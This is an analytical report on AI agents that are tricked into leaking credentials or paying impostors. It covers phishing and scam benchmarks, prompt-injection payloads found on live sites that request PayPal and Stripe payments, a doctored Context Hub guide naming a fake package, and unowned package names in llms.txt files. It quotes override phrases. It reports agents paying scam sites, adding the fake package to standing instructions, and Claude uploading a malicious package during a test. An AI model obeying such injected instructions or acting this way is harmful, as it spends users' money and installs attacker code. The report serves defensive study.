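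The remaining 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 is one case in eight, the same share as the phishing cases that used the correct domain over an unencrypted connection. Comparing domains could not catch those cases, so Sonnet 5 may have recognised nearly every false address once it had the genuine one. This is much better evidence for a trusted reference than Zscaler's test, but the models received the genuine address and the instruction to compare domains together, so the experiment does not show how much the address would have helped on its own.

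General advice to act safely helped far less. GPT-5-mini still leaked in 70.3% of cases after a general safety reminder. Asking the agent to vet the link before logging in had more effect. GPT-5-mini's leakage fell to 9.4%, compared with 59.9% for a neutral request, but it failed to log in to 46.9% of the genuine sites. Not all of these failures count against the model, because the user had told it to stop if it was unsure, and in half of the scenarios it had no official address to check.

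### Few agents finished the task on the genuine site

An agent that rejects a fraudulent link may leave the user with an unpaid bill or a locked account. Ahmed and colleagues built a third setting to test whether agents could recover. A phishing email referred to a genuine task, and the agent could find the real address in either the stored account record or an earlier email from the service. To succeed, the agent had to send the right password to the genuine site without giving anything to the attacker.

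GPT-5-mini recovered most often, in 27.7% of 672 cases. It leaked in 10.4% and did neither in 61.9%. Its recovery rate was 38.1% when the account record contained the full login address and 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email. Among the other models, recovery ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.8 to 13.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, which leaked more than twice as often as it recovered.

Opus 4.8 also leaked nothing in this setting. In a breakdown of 768 cases, it referred 722 to the user or otherwise flagged them, and ignored 46. That is a poor score on recovery, but many people would want an agent with access to their bank account to behave this way. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 328 cases and ignored 397, so its users often would not have learned that anything was wrong.

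### Recognising a scam and acting on it

Both Zscaler's agent and the cautious user's agent had a reminder to question the site. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference such a reminder makes. They built working copies of 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate sites on their own computers. They then ran six models twice on the same sites, once with an ordinary task, such as buying a product, and once with instructions to look around and say whether the site was a scam.

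When Wu and colleagues asked directly, the models recognised 88% to 100% of the scams. During ordinary tasks, they took the harmful final step on 11% to 35% of the scam sites. The gap was widest for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which recognised 98% of the scams when asked but completed the payment or disclosure on 35% of the sites during a task. A test like Zscaler's, which asks for a verdict on a site, can therefore make agents look safer than they are during ordinary tasks.

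Some agents noticed a problem and continued anyway. One sent a $150 deposit for a rental home to a private owner, even though, according to the site, the deposit would not count towards the rent. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated the user's original request as permission to accept terms the website had added. A one-sentence warning made agents harder to deceive, but also less likely to complete tasks on legitimate sites.

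The agents were also more willing to make payments than to hand over credentials or wallet details. If that is true more generally, the leakage rates in CredLeakBench may understate how readily the same models would pay an impostor. But the two benchmarks are hard to compare because ScamWorld covers many kinds of fraud besides lookalike sites. The researchers also had to add the suspicious claim or condition to about half of its scam sites, so that the agent had something to notice before it paid.

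### Two tests from 2025

Early in 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* that how an agent reached a site could matter more than the site itself. They studied Computer Use, an early Anthropic agent that could operate a web browser. The team, mostly from Columbia University, made up a luxury refrigerator and built a website for it with a form that asked for card details. They then posted about the product on the discussion site Reddit, with a link to the website and an instruction to go there and complete the user's request.

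The agent held a made-up user's address and card number. It gave away the card details in all ten trials when it reached the website from a Reddit post, but in none of ten when the researchers gave it the URL directly. The researchers had also planned to measure success rates for MultiOn, another commercial agent, but its maker had taken it offline.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's trust in established platforms. That may be right, but the Reddit posts also contained an instruction that was missing from the direct trials. Testing the same post on an unknown forum would have shown whether Reddit's reputation mattered or the instruction was enough. The difference between ten and zero is too large to attribute to chance, but the result covers only one product from a time when such agents were new. The form also collected card details without charging the cards.

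Starting directly on the site did not protect a different agent a few months later. For *Scamlexity*, Guardio, a security company that sells protection against scams, tested Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Guardio made a fake Walmart shop, opened it in the browser and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the order without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user.

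In August, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Comet had stopped only occasionally. In its own account, Guardio gives no numbers and does not say which outcome was most common. In this test, the user was already on the fake site when the agent took over, so an agent that assumed the user had chosen the shop would have had little reason to check the address.

### Fake Russell & Bromley shops in ChatGPT's answers

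Human shoppers suffered the best-documented losses connected with lookalike sites and AI recommendations. In June 2026, Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reported that Ask Silver, a British service that checks suspected scams, had found clones of two British retailers among ChatGPT's sources when users asked it for shopping recommendations. The retailers were the shoe and bag brand Russell & Bromley and the home furnishings chain Dunelm.

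Ask Silver gave its own account in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a joint announcement with National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body. In it, Ask Silver's co-founder, Alex Somervell, says the company came across the trend through people who used its free scam checker. The announcement lists five clone sites. One address is a misspelling of Dunelm, and the other four add hyphens or words such as "official" and "London" to Russell & Bromley's name.

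According to the announcement, the sites take payment for goods that never arrive, and AI recommendations bring them hundreds of visitors a day. It does not explain how Ask Silver measured this traffic. TechSpot adds that the sites steal buyers' payment details. Vorniceanu (2026), in an article on the views of the payments consultant Chris Jones, states that shoppers who followed the links lost money. None of these accounts gives the number of victims or the total loss, or traces a single buyer from a ChatGPT answer to an order that never arrived. In the cases they describe, people read a recommendation and made the purchases themselves, without an agent buying for them.

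The announcement's explanation of how the clones got into the answers is doubtful. It describes "poisoning", in which criminals plant documents in a model's training data, and cites research showing that a fairly small number of documents can be enough. But it gives no evidence that anyone did this here. ChatGPT cited the clones as web sources, which suggests that its search function simply found them, as an ordinary search engine might have.

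Russell & Bromley was also easy to imitate. It went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in January 2026, and the retailer Next took it over. Vorniceanu explains that this left no separate official site against which a shopper or an AI system could check the clones. The tests with DeBank and the fictional services had a single genuine address that worked as a reference. For Russell & Bromley, an agent would have had to know about the takeover and go to Next instead.

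## Payment instructions that security firms found on live websites

Some website authors write an instruction to pay into a page for an AI agent to find, without imitating a company or inventing a plausible fee. Unit 42 published twelve examples of injected text in March 2026, and in four of them the author wanted money. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten pages that the security company Forcepoint had found, including two with payment instructions. Unit 42 had also reported one of these, a PayPal instruction, so the two firms found five different attempts. One was the running-shoe page, and the other four asked for a subscription, two donations and a transfer of $5,000.

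| What the page wanted | Where the author put the instruction | What an agent would have needed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid "Pro" subscription | A script that the page loads | A full browser, the user's Google login and probably a stored card | Unit 42 |
| A donation through Stripe | Metadata tags on a site about 3D models | Access to the page's code and a card | Unit 42 |
| A donation through Stripe | Metadata tags on a different site | Access to the page's code and a card | Sewani |
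| $5,000 through PayPal | A comment in the page's code | Access to the page's code and a funded PayPal account | Both |

Neither firm reports testing these pages on an agent, so the third column is a deduction from how each page delivers its text.

### A subscription that starts with a Google login

The subscription page's instruction was in a JavaScript file, which a browser runs after it loads the page. It accompanied a description of the "Pro" plan's request limits, speed and features. The agent was to take the user to a subscription page and start a login with the user's Google account.

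An agent that downloads only a page's initial code would not receive this text, but one that controls a full browser could. If the user was already logged in to Google, that agent might get through the first step, the login, without a password. Unit 42 does not describe the later steps, but the agent would presumably have needed a card to buy the plan.

Unit 42 classes the case as an unauthorised transaction but does not identify who wrote the instructions. The landing page and the subscription page have the same name in their addresses, so the writer could be a pushy seller advertising its own product, or an impostor, since anyone can register a similar address. Either way, the agent would have spent the user's money without permission, though a genuine seller would have provided a service in return.

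### Two hidden requests for donations

Both donation requests were in meta tags, a common form of page metadata. On the site Unit 42 found, the tags described 3D models and their uses and included a link to a Stripe payment page. The site Sewani found used an invented category of metadata for AI actions, with one tag for the purpose and another for the payment link. Sewani thinks this category imitates the metadata that websites use for link previews on social media, so that an agent would treat it as authoritative. The site also included a keyword that Sewani thinks was meant to trigger deeper reasoning.

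These requests differ from an honest website's request for donations because they were written for software that might hold someone else's card, and were placed where the card's owner would not see them. A site that gives away 3D models would have a good reason to ask for donations openly. Neither firm gives the amounts or names the owners of the Stripe accounts. Sewani does not connect the second site with the one Unit 42 had reported a month earlier, although the method is much the same.

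Software that reduces a page to text usually drops meta tags, along with JSON-LD blocks like the one in the fake Python documentation. An agent that read the page's code would have received the link, but it would still have needed a card and permission to use it.

### The $5,000 PayPal instruction

Unit 42 found the PayPal instruction on two sites, and Sewani reports one of them. The instruction was for the agent to open a PayPal link, send $5,000 and confirm the purchase.

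The two firms describe the hiding place differently. Sewani found the instruction in an HTML comment, a note in the page's code that browsers do not display. Unit 42 lists it under CSS rendering suppression, which normally means that the page's layout code hides the text. Unit 42's screenshot shows a comment, and the firm gave the same label to a comment on another site, so it probably counts comments as suppressed rendering. The distinction matters because a simple text extractor often keeps text that CSS hides but drops comments.

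According to Sewani, browser agents with saved payment details, AI financial assistants and agents with access to digital wallets could have made the transfer. The agent would also have needed to be able to send $5,000 without asking for approval, more than 1,600 times the fee on the fake Python library's page.

Sewani argues that the exact amount, link and steps show that the page was an attack ready for use and not a probe, but a prankster could have written the same line. The line included no reason for the agent to pay, and the PayPal account has the same name as one of the two sites, so whoever wrote it made little attempt to disguise who would get the money. The page may still have been a serious attempt at theft, because adding a line to a web page costs almost nothing and a single agent that complied would have paid $5,000.

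Sewani also infers from the choice of PayPal that the author expected models to check whether a link looks trustworthy. But the author may have chosen PayPal because it was the easiest way to collect money, and a link to a genuine payment company reveals little about who receives the payment.

### What Unit 42's percentages measure

Unit 42 also sorted all the injections in its telemetry, the data its security products collect, by purpose. The most common purpose, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe in the middle of a summary. Destroying data came second at 14.2%, and getting past AI content moderation third at 9.5%. Unit 42 gives no figure for unauthorised transactions, but they are not in the top three, so their share cannot be above 9.5%.

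Visible plain text was the most common way to deliver an instruction, at 37.8%. HTML attributes, the settings inside a page's tags, accounted for 19.8% according to the article's text and 18.6% according to its chart. The 19.8% figure is probably right, because with it the chart's shares add up to exactly 100% rather than 98.8%. Suppressed rendering made up 16.9%, and off-screen text, the method on the running-shoe page and in the fake Python documentation, only 3.5%.

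Social engineering, such as the fake test on the running-shoe page, made up 85.2% of the methods used to get the model to obey. Another 7.0% used punctuation that seems to close one block of data and open another, and 2.1% repeated the command in several languages.

These percentages are shares of detections, so they cannot show which methods work. If 85 of 100 detected instructions used social engineering, the share would be 85% even if every agent ignored them. Unit 42 also does not publish the total number of detections, so 9.5% could mean 19 out of 200 or 1,900 out of 20,000. Methods that are easy to detect may also be overrepresented.

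*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports success rates, but for a task without payments. The researchers took 100 different injections from live pages and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in about 1.6% of trials. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when software had stripped the page down to plain text, and the smallest models reached 8.0% in that format. The rate was 1.1% with the page's full HTML, partly because some pages were too long for the models to process. The HTML also shows which text is hidden or in a comment, which may make models less likely to follow it.

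The PayPal instruction and the two donation requests would have reached a model mainly through the page's code rather than its plain text, where models were easiest to influence. The experiment also does not show whether a model that writes an odd summary would go on to open a payment page and send money.

The same study found a much smaller share of visible injections than Unit 42 did. About 87% of its 15,387 injections were invisible to a human visitor. More than half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. Unit 42 does not list headers among its delivery methods, but this explains only part of the gap. Among injections in ordinary page elements that were still there when the researchers checked, 8% were visible, compared with 37.8% of all Unit 42's detections. The samples also differed, and Unit 42 does not explain how it tested visibility. If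 Unit 42's figure is closer to what agents encounter, a filter that removes hidden text would miss more than a third of injections.

### Google's search for injections in a web archive

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. The archive consists mostly of static pages in English, such as blogs and forums, and leaves out most social media. Google first looked for known injection phrases. It then used its language model Gemini to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage and assess whether the passage fitted the rest of the document, and people reviewed the results.

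Google sorted most of what it found into six groups: harmless pranks, guidance for AI summaries, business promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, data theft, and file destruction. It describes no attempt to obtain a payment. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* covers an October 2025 snapshot of the same archive and two other sources, and its categories of aims don't include payment either.

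| Study | What the researchers searched | Confirmed injections | Payment attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | The firm's own telemetry | No total published | 4 of 12 published examples |
| Sewani | Pages on which Forcepoint's telemetry found known phrases | 10 described | 2 of 10 |
| Google | Several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl | No total published | None described |
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses and two other sources | 15,387 | No such category |

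Security firms choose striking examples for publication, so the proportions of payment attempts in their samples, four out of twelve and two out of ten, can't be used to estimate how common such attempts are among all injections. In the broader searches, payment attempts were either rare or in a form that the search phrases did not match.

Google considered most of the attempts crude. Many appeared to come from individual website authors who were experimenting or playing pranks, and Google saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. It thought an instruction to delete all the files on a user's computer was unlikely to succeed. Unit 42 rated similar instructions critical, its highest category. Unit 42 graded intent, while Google also considered whether an agent would obey, so the firms disagree less than their assessments suggest.

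Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, it is unclear whether the number of pages rose from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work. Four months of data provide little support for this forecast.

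### Attackers and security writers use the same phrases

Sewani's search started from phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM". Security companies' blog posts and research papers about these attacks can contain the same phrases, so a program that only compares text will flag them along with the malicious pages. Google had the same problem, and most of the results of its first, simple searches were harmless.

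*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* measured how large the problem is by searching Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases. It found 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 (43%) were instructions to an AI system. The rest were in places like tutorials, code examples and news reports. Separating the two groups required clustering similar matches and reviewing them by hand.

Sewani suggests looking at the context of a phrase. A defender can check whether the author concealed it and whether it is a command to an AI system or only an example. Both checks help, but neither is conclusive. One of Sewani's ten cases, a command to delete files, was in plain view. Unit 42's article on these attacks opens with a real command to AI agents, but a protective one that tells them to treat the page as educational and not to follow the attack commands it describes.

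Phrase matching also misses attacks that don't use the phrases being searched for, such as the visible licence fee in the fake Python documentation or a wrong payment address in an otherwise normal guide. The surveys are therefore poorly suited to measuring poisoned documentation and may have missed many pages that could cost an agent's user money.

### Hidden text as a protest

Not all confirmed injections come from criminals. One of Unit 42's twelve examples is on the personal website of Bailey, a web designer and writer, who hid an instruction to repeat the word "cabbage" an enormous number of times. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey explains that the instruction was a protest against companies that copy people's writing to train AI models. It was meant to waste the companies' computing time, though Bailey was not sure it would work. Unit 42 rated the page as low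 severity, a category that includes playful and protective instructions, but still listed its address among "indicators of compromise", or traces of an attack.

In Go Make Things' *Poisoning the AI well*, another web developer describes using Bailey's idea on every page of a website, with an instruction to produce a sea shanty. The developer hid the text from sighted visitors and from blind visitors' screen readers.

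The reused templates that Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tooling may have an innocent explanation, because web developers who copy a trick from each other's blogs would leave the same pattern. Sewani's evidence includes a site about design principles whose author had hidden an instruction in the same two ways. Sewani thinks this page may be a test to find vulnerable AI systems before a more harmful attack. Nothing shows that the site's author had read either post, but shared wording alone is weak evidence of organised crime.

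### Active weaponisation without a confirmed payment

Unit 42 writes that indirect prompt injection "is being actively weaponized", and Sewani uses almost the same words. This is fair if it means that people publish text intended to make AI agents do harm. The PayPal page is a plausible example. Sewani's article also reports this page, but it may not independently confirm Unit 42's report, since Unit 42 had already published the address before the article appeared.

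The phrase also suggests that the attacks work, which neither firm has shown. Neither reports a payment by an agent, though they could have missed one, since neither cites information from PayPal or Stripe. Sewani states that every case ends with an agent carrying out a real action, but presents only the text on the pages as evidence. Unit 42 is more careful when discussing a scam advertisement whose author tried to get it past AI reviewers, saying that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a system in use.

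Both firms sell protection against the threat they describe. Unit 42 recommends four of its parent company's products in the article, and Sewani tells Forcepoint's customers that its software blocks the listed addresses. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about words like "weaponized", which go further than the evidence, but not to doubt that the pages existed, since the firms published the addresses and screenshots. Google has a commercial interest too. It sells AI models and wants people to consider them safe, so it benefits from a finding that most attacks are crude.

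## Genuine documentation that sends agents to the wrong place

A page can belong to the right company, contain no text meant to manipulate a model, and still direct an agent to something a stranger controls. In 2026, researchers studied two ways this can happen. An attacker can add a false step to a shared library of documents that agents already use, or a company can mention a software package or web domain that nobody owns, which an attacker can then register. Both cases concern installing software, and neither involved a payment.

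### How documents enter Context Hub

Context Hub is an open-source tool that gives coding agents API documentation from a shared collection. The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced it by asking whether agents should have their own version of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. By March 2026, the collection held more than 1,000 documents.

Contributors submit a document as a pull request, a proposal on GitHub to add or change files. If a maintainer accepts it, the document goes to the servers that distribute the collection, where agents can fetch it. Shmueli (2026), in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, found no check on the contributor's identity and no automated screening of the text at any stage. Contributors could also label their own documents as official. An attacker therefore needed only a maintainer's acceptance to make a malicious document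 available to agents.

Shmueli develops LAP, an open-source alternative to Context Hub that builds its documents from companies' official API specifications and accepts no community contributions. LAP therefore benefits from a result that makes such contributions look dangerous. Shmueli discloses this interest, and the article gives the prompts, the detection method and the results for every setting, so others could repeat the test.

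### Two guides with an invented package

Shmueli wrote two doctored guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout. Each guide required an extra Python package that did not exist, with a plausible name that suggested security or verification.

The package's name was in the installation commands and the sample code. The guide also told the agent to add a rule to CLAUDE.md requiring the package. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing instructions from this file when it works on a project. In the Stripe guide, the rule presented the package as a requirement of the card industry's security standard.

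Shmueli never submitted the guides to the public collection. Claude Code received them from a copy of Context Hub on the test computer, in the same form as genuine documents. This kept the false guides away from real users but skipped the maintainers' review, so the test does not show whether a maintainer would have accepted them.

The agent ran on three Anthropic models: Haiku (the smallest), Sonnet, and Opus (the most capable). Each model worked with each guide 40 times, ten at each of four effort settings, for 240 runs in total. A script then searched the project's files for the package's name.

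| Model and guide | Added the package to the project | Added it to the standing instructions | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Haiku, Stripe | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 53% | 58% | 48% |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 35% | 58% | 48% |
| Opus, Plaid | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Opus, Stripe | 0% | 38% | 23% |

Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the package and added it in the same run. It added the package less often with more effort, in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort settings and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Haiku added it in every run at every setting.

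Opus never added the package to the code, but in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs it listed the package as a dependency in the project's standing instructions. Shmueli argues that other programmers and later AI sessions would inherit this instruction once the file was in the project's shared history. That is plausible but untested, because the script reset the project after every run and no later session read the altered file.

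The prompts probably raised the rates, because Shmueli told the agent always to consult Context Hub and to follow the setup steps in its documents. An agent that added the package was therefore also doing what its user had asked. Many programmers give such instructions, but a user who asked only for a working checkout page might have got a different result. The article doesn't give the models' version numbers, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

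Writing a package's name into a file does no harm by itself. In the test, trying to install the package would only have produced an error. A real attacker would register the name first, and their code could then run during installation with all the programmer's permissions.

### No public reply from the maintainers

Shmueli did not report the findings to Context Hub's maintainers, saying they had not responded to earlier warnings. A user had filed a detailed vulnerability report on 12 March 2026, and the project assigned it to a core team member, who did not publicly acknowledge it. Three proposed security fixes were open but unreviewed, including one that would have checked that documents had not changed on their way to the agent. By contrast, the project often added new documentation within hours, and some core members approved their own changes almost immediately.

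This describes the project between 20 and 23 March, when Shmueli ran the test. A young project might well be slow to deal with security reports, and the maintainers may have discussed them privately or acted later.

Context7, another documentation service, had a similar weakness. In February 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed that one Context7 feature passed text from an attacker to agents without filtering it. Upstash, the company behind Context7, published a fix on 23 February.

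### Files that websites publish for AI readers

Companies' own mistakes in their documentation can also send agents to the wrong place. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which Howard (2024) proposed in *The /llms.txt file, v2* as a standard way to help agents use a website. The file contains a title, a short summary and links to the most important pages. A longer companion file, llms-full.txt, usually contains the text of the pages themselves. For a software company, that text often includes installation commands.

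Deliberate attacks in these files are rare so far. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covered 584,107 files and flagged ten as serious prompt injections. Four were genuine, and appeared to be jokes or demonstrations by technically skilled people. But Common Crawl searched for suspicious wording, and that method would miss an installation command containing a wrong name.

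Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports that researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) and big technology firms. They found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files. On 120 sites, a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

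That is 1.9% of the domains, but the share on the web as a whole could be very different because Pandex studied an unusual group of websites. If no domain had more than one file of each kind, at least two thirds of the domains in the study published at least one of these files. In Common Crawl's much broader sample, only about 12% of the addresses returned an llms.txt file with text in it.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* quotes from Pandex's own report and gives slightly different figures of 8,565 files and 237 faulty references. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*, a Bosnian news report, gives 8,265 files and 227 commands. At least one of these articles presumably contains a typing error, but on either count the 120 sites averaged about two faulty references each.

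### Why a company would name something it doesn't own

Software registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) give a package name to the first person who asks for it. If a company's documentation includes an install command with a package name that nobody has registered, a stranger can register it and decide what people and agents download when they run the command.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several ways such names get into documentation. The company may have renamed or abandoned a package, an employee may have miscopied the name, or a language model may have invented it while drafting. Domains cause the same problem when their registration expires. Pandex also found abandoned addresses on hosting services, where a new customer can claim a name that a previous customer gave up.

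Errors like these can go uncorrected for a long time because few people look at the files. Tom's Hardware points out that llms.txt does not appear in a visitor's browser, so a company can easily forget to update it. Common Crawl found one site whose file listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, although the site's actual access rules allowed it.

Alon Hertz, one of the Pandex researchers, distinguishes this from prompt injection because the company may have written the instruction honestly, with no attacker involved. The danger comes later, when somebody else claims the name. A reader quotes Hertz's explanation below Schneier (2026), *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*.

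### What the contact from a Fortune 500 company proves

The researchers registered a handful of the free names and published packages under them. When a computer ran one of these packages, it sent a message to Pandex's server. Tom's Hardware reports that the first message arrived after four minutes. According to Ars Technica, the server received one from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups.

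Such a message proves that a computer ran the code, but a fast response does not prove that an AI agent was responsible, because security companies automatically install new packages to examine them. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* describes an accidental demonstration. During a security test at Anthropic, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI because a document in the test environment named it. The package was public for about an hour and reached 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company whose scanner routinely installs packages from PyPI.

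Pandex's packages also recorded the chain of programs that led to each installation, which was better evidence than timing of what had started it. If Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, opens a command line and starts the package installer, all three programs appear in the chain. Codex does not appear if a programmer types the same command into an ordinary terminal or if a conventional scanner installs the package. The chains showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, had started some of the installations.

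This establishes that AI agents installed the researchers' packages on computers outside the researchers' control. It leaves several gaps:

- The news reports do not give the number of contacts that came from agents, or state whether the first Fortune 500 contact was one of them.
- The chain does not reveal where the agent found the name. It may have read llms.txt, but the same command could also have been on an ordinary documentation page or in the user's request.
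- A person may have approved the command, since many coding agents can ask before they run one.
- A security analyst who used a coding agent to inspect the new package would have produced the same kind of chain.

The second gap is important because agents seldom read most of these files. Ahrefs, which sells website analytics, found that 97% of the llms.txt files on its customers' domains received no requests in May 2026. Named AI tools made 19.5% of the requests to the rest. But Claude Code ranked second among those tools by number of requests, so coding agents are some of the more likely readers. They would also have more reason to visit a software company's documentation than most of the sites in the sample.

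In a separate test that linked documentation to installation more directly, Pandex researchers asked agents to build and run a project with a vendor's software, using all of the vendor's documentation. The request didn't mention llms.txt or include a link. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's Luna and Sol models ran the researchers' package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort 30% of the time. The article doesn't give the number of runs, and its conclusion that the most advanced models are the most vulnerable doesn't fit well with the lower rate for Opus 4.8, which is also an advanced model. The results do show that an ordinary programming request can lead an agent to run the package.

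Hertz made much the same point in an Ars Technica interview that Schneier quotes: "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth." Hertz said the people who supervise the agents do not question the documents either.

### A stranger claimed the name in Clerk's file

Clerk sells software that handles logins for websites. According to Mondo, Clerk's file for AI readers contained a command to run a package that was supposed to repair login protection, but nobody had registered the package's name. A stranger registered the name before the researchers could and used it for malware. Clerk corrected the file, and Mondo knows of no resulting infection.

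OSV, a public database of malicious software, recorded the package in July 2026 as *MAL-2026-11069* (2026). The package had no working function. When installed, it sent the user's account name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an outside server. OSV classes this as reconnaissance, a way to find out who is installing the package.

The behaviour closely resembles that of Pandex's own harmless packages. OSV does not identify the publisher, who may have been a criminal preparing a later attack or another researcher looking for the same weakness. The case is still the best evidence that the risk is practical, because an outsider took control of a name in a genuine company's instructions, though it does not show that anyone lost money.

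### From a package name to a payment address

Neither Shmueli nor Pandex gave an agent a wallet. But it is reasonable to infer that an agent that installs a package because trusted documentation names it might, for the same reason, pay an address listed on the same page.

Websites have also begun to publish payment information for agents. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, describe a tool from the internet company Cloudflare that checks, among other things, whether a site supports x402 and two other standards for purchases by agents. In its llms.txt file, reproduced in *Anna's Archive's Message to LLMs Hits 687 Points on HN* (2026), the online library Anna's Archive asks language models to donate if they can. The request is genuine, but anyone able to edit the file could direct donors to a different account.

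The Context Hub attack would need little change to work against agents that make payments. The attacker would contribute a guide with an altered payment address instead of a false package, and would not need to write any malicious code.

A domain can expire and pass to a stranger, unlike a blockchain wallet address, which depends on a secret key that only the owner has. Suppose a company closes a paid weather service and lets its domain lapse, but an old guide still sends agents there. Whoever registers the domain next can set up a server that requests five cents for each forecast. Under x402, the server specifies which wallet the agent should pay, so the new owner would name their own.

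Agents may not pay as readily as they install packages. Installing packages is routine in programming, and users often let agents do it without asking first. A payment may require approval or exceed a spending limit, and a model may have learned to be more careful with money. However, Wu and colleagues found that agents made payments more readily than they disclosed credentials, and four models paid the licence fee in Zscaler's test even though the whole documentation page was fake.

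Researchers could settle much of this by giving agents a test wallet and a genuine guide, with the correct payee in half of the runs and an altered one in the other half, and comparing how often the agents paid. They would also need to search real documentation for lapsed payment domains, which Pandex's published figures do not separate from other domains. To show an actual loss, they would need to trace a payment from such a page to the account of the domain's new owner.

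The installed software could also give an attacker access to the money. Shmueli notes that code in a malicious package could read the passwords and API keys stored on a programmer's computer. If a wallet's secret key were stored there too, the attacker could empty the wallet without persuading the agent to pay anyone. None of the reports on Context Hub or the llms.txt files describes such a theft.

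### What publishers can do

A shared library such as Context Hub can check contributions before agents see them. Shmueli proposes software that scans every document for commands and for packages it cannot verify. The software could also flag payment addresses, and a maintainer could ask the company concerned to confirm any new payee. Someone other than the author should approve each change. Review will still miss some attacks, because a busy maintainer may accept a package whose name sounds like something Stripe would publish.

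The library could also stop letting contributors decide whether a document is official. Shmueli recommends requiring cryptographic proof that the contributor controls the company's domain. The company could go further and sign the document with a secret key. The agent's software would check the signature against the company's public key and reject any copy altered after signing. This works only if the software has the right public key and performs the check.

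Signing Clerk's file would not have helped, because signing only protects a document against changes by other people, and Clerk had published the faulty command itself. The signature would have been valid before and after the stranger registered the package.

Publishers can also number their documents and keep each version unchanged, so that an agent continues to use a reviewed copy. Mercur, a toolkit for building online marketplaces, includes its documentation in the software package that developers install, so the agent reads the text for the installed version instead of the current website. But an error stays in the agent's copy until the developer updates it, even if the company has already corrected the website.

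If the document is on a website, the publisher should at least monitor it for changes. webhosting.today (2026) found llms.txt files at 110 companies in the hosting industry, and none had a control that would detect an edit. A simple program could compare the published file with an approved copy every hour and alert an employee to any difference.

Names that lapse require a different check, because the document stays the same while the owner of the name changes. A publisher can extract every package, domain and payment link from its documentation and look each one up regularly. Checking only that a name exists is not enough, because Clerk's command would have failed that check while the name was free and passed it once a stranger had taken it. The publisher also needs a list of expected owners to compare with the registry's current records.

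Companies can prevent some of these cases by registering a package name before they mention it in a draft, even if the package is empty. They should also keep the domain of a service they have closed, particularly one that charged for access, because old copies of its documentation may remain in use long after the company corrects the original.

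## A paid API that sets its own price: the x402 client flaw

Someone who takes over a lapsed domain or writes a false guide can send an agent to a paid API, but the agent's software still has to sign the payment. Under x402, the seller proposes the amount. Until August 2026, the standard x402 client software by default signed for any amount the seller proposed, even the wallet's entire balance of a token. The security company V12 described this flaw in October 2026.

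### One paid request from start to finish

x402 takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which a server can send in place of the data that somebody requested. The client is the software that makes requests and signs payments for the agent. It is ordinary code and runs outside the language model.

Suppose a coding agent needs a weather forecast that costs one cent. Coinbase's *How it works* divides the exchange into nine steps, which come down to six stages:

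1. Request. The client asks the server for the forecast.
2. Price. The server replies with code 402 and a list of payment options. Each option names a blockchain, a token, an amount and a recipient.
3. Choice and signature. The client picks an option, signs a transfer of that amount to that recipient, and repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.
4. Check. The server passes the signed transfer to a facilitator, which verifies it.
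5. Settlement. The server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to submit the transfer to the blockchain. The money moves.
6. Delivery. The server sends the forecast and confirms the payment.

The facilitator never holds the money, as Cloudflare explains. It only checks and submits a transfer that the client has already signed.

The x402 specification gives the seller control of nearly all the terms.

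| Part of the payment | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Blockchain, token and amount | Seller |
| Recipient's wallet | Seller |
| Time allowed for payment | Seller |
| Description of what is for sale | Seller |
| Choice among the seller's options | Client |
| Paying wallet and its signature | Client |
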